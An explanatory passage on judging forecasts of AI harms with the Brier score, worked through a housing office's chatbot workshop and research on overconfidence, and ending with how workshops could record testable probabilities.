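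Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on how the question was worded. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that this didn't count because the models were already out, though a newspaper reader might well have said that it did.

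### Scoring a probability

A yes-or-no question with a deadline can be scored with the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose participants in the housing office's workshop estimate the probability that each of four harms will occur in the chatbot's first six months. For comparison, the organiser writes down how often each harm occurred in other cities with a similar chatbot.

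| Harm | Workshop | Other cities | Did it happen? | Workshop's score | Other cities' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment deadlines | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| One tenant sees another's data | 30% | 10% | No | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Tenants can't reach a clerk | 40% | 30% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| A tenant is evicted after wrong advice | 10% | 5% | No | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.125** | **0.166** |

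The workshop's forecasts were more accurate than the figures from other cities, so its participants apparently knew something about this office. But with only four harms, the difference could easily be luck, and an organiser would need dozens of such forecasts to be reasonably sure.

Participants can't improve their expected score by overstating or understating a risk. If they believe a harm has a 30% chance, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 60% to get the manager's attention, or 0% to avoid trouble, gives a worse expected score of 0.30.

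The score also penalizes overconfidence, which is common. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people chose the more frequent of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. Their average Brier score on those answers would be about 0.26, slightly worse than if they had said 50% every time. If they had said 73%, it would have been about 0.20. A 20-minute lesson on odds and probabilities improved people's judgement somewhat, but they remained overconfident.

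Experts can be overconfident too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

The Brier score is of little use for very rare harms. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 1% can expect a score of 0.0099, and one who says 5% can expect 0.0115. It would take a great many forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart, and hopefully there will never be enough disasters to do so. This score therefore can't test forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 well, whether or not one occurs.

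### What a workshop would have to write down

Most workshops on AI harm list worries without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from the list. To allow scoring, the organisers would also have to make each worry testable, as in the earlier example of wrong payment deadlines, and name someone to settle doubtful cases.

Each participant should then write down a probability before the discussion starts, since people tend to move towards whoever speaks first. If the office might act on the warning, participants should give a second probability that assumes it does, as the Delphi panel did, and the organiser should record whether the office acted. Someone also has to check every item after six months, including those nobody has complained about.

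Recording forecasts takes more work than sticking notes on a wall, but it can work even for vague worries. Although OpenAI's testers couldn't say what was wrong with the GPT-4o update, each could have written down the chance that the company would withdraw it within a month. If they had done this for every update, OpenAI would know by now how well their unease predicts withdrawals.

The form should have one more line for the chance that the office will record a serious harm that isn't on the list. Participants will probably underestimate this chance, as people did in the fault-tree experiments. After a few dozen workshops, the organisers would know the size of the error and could correct for it.
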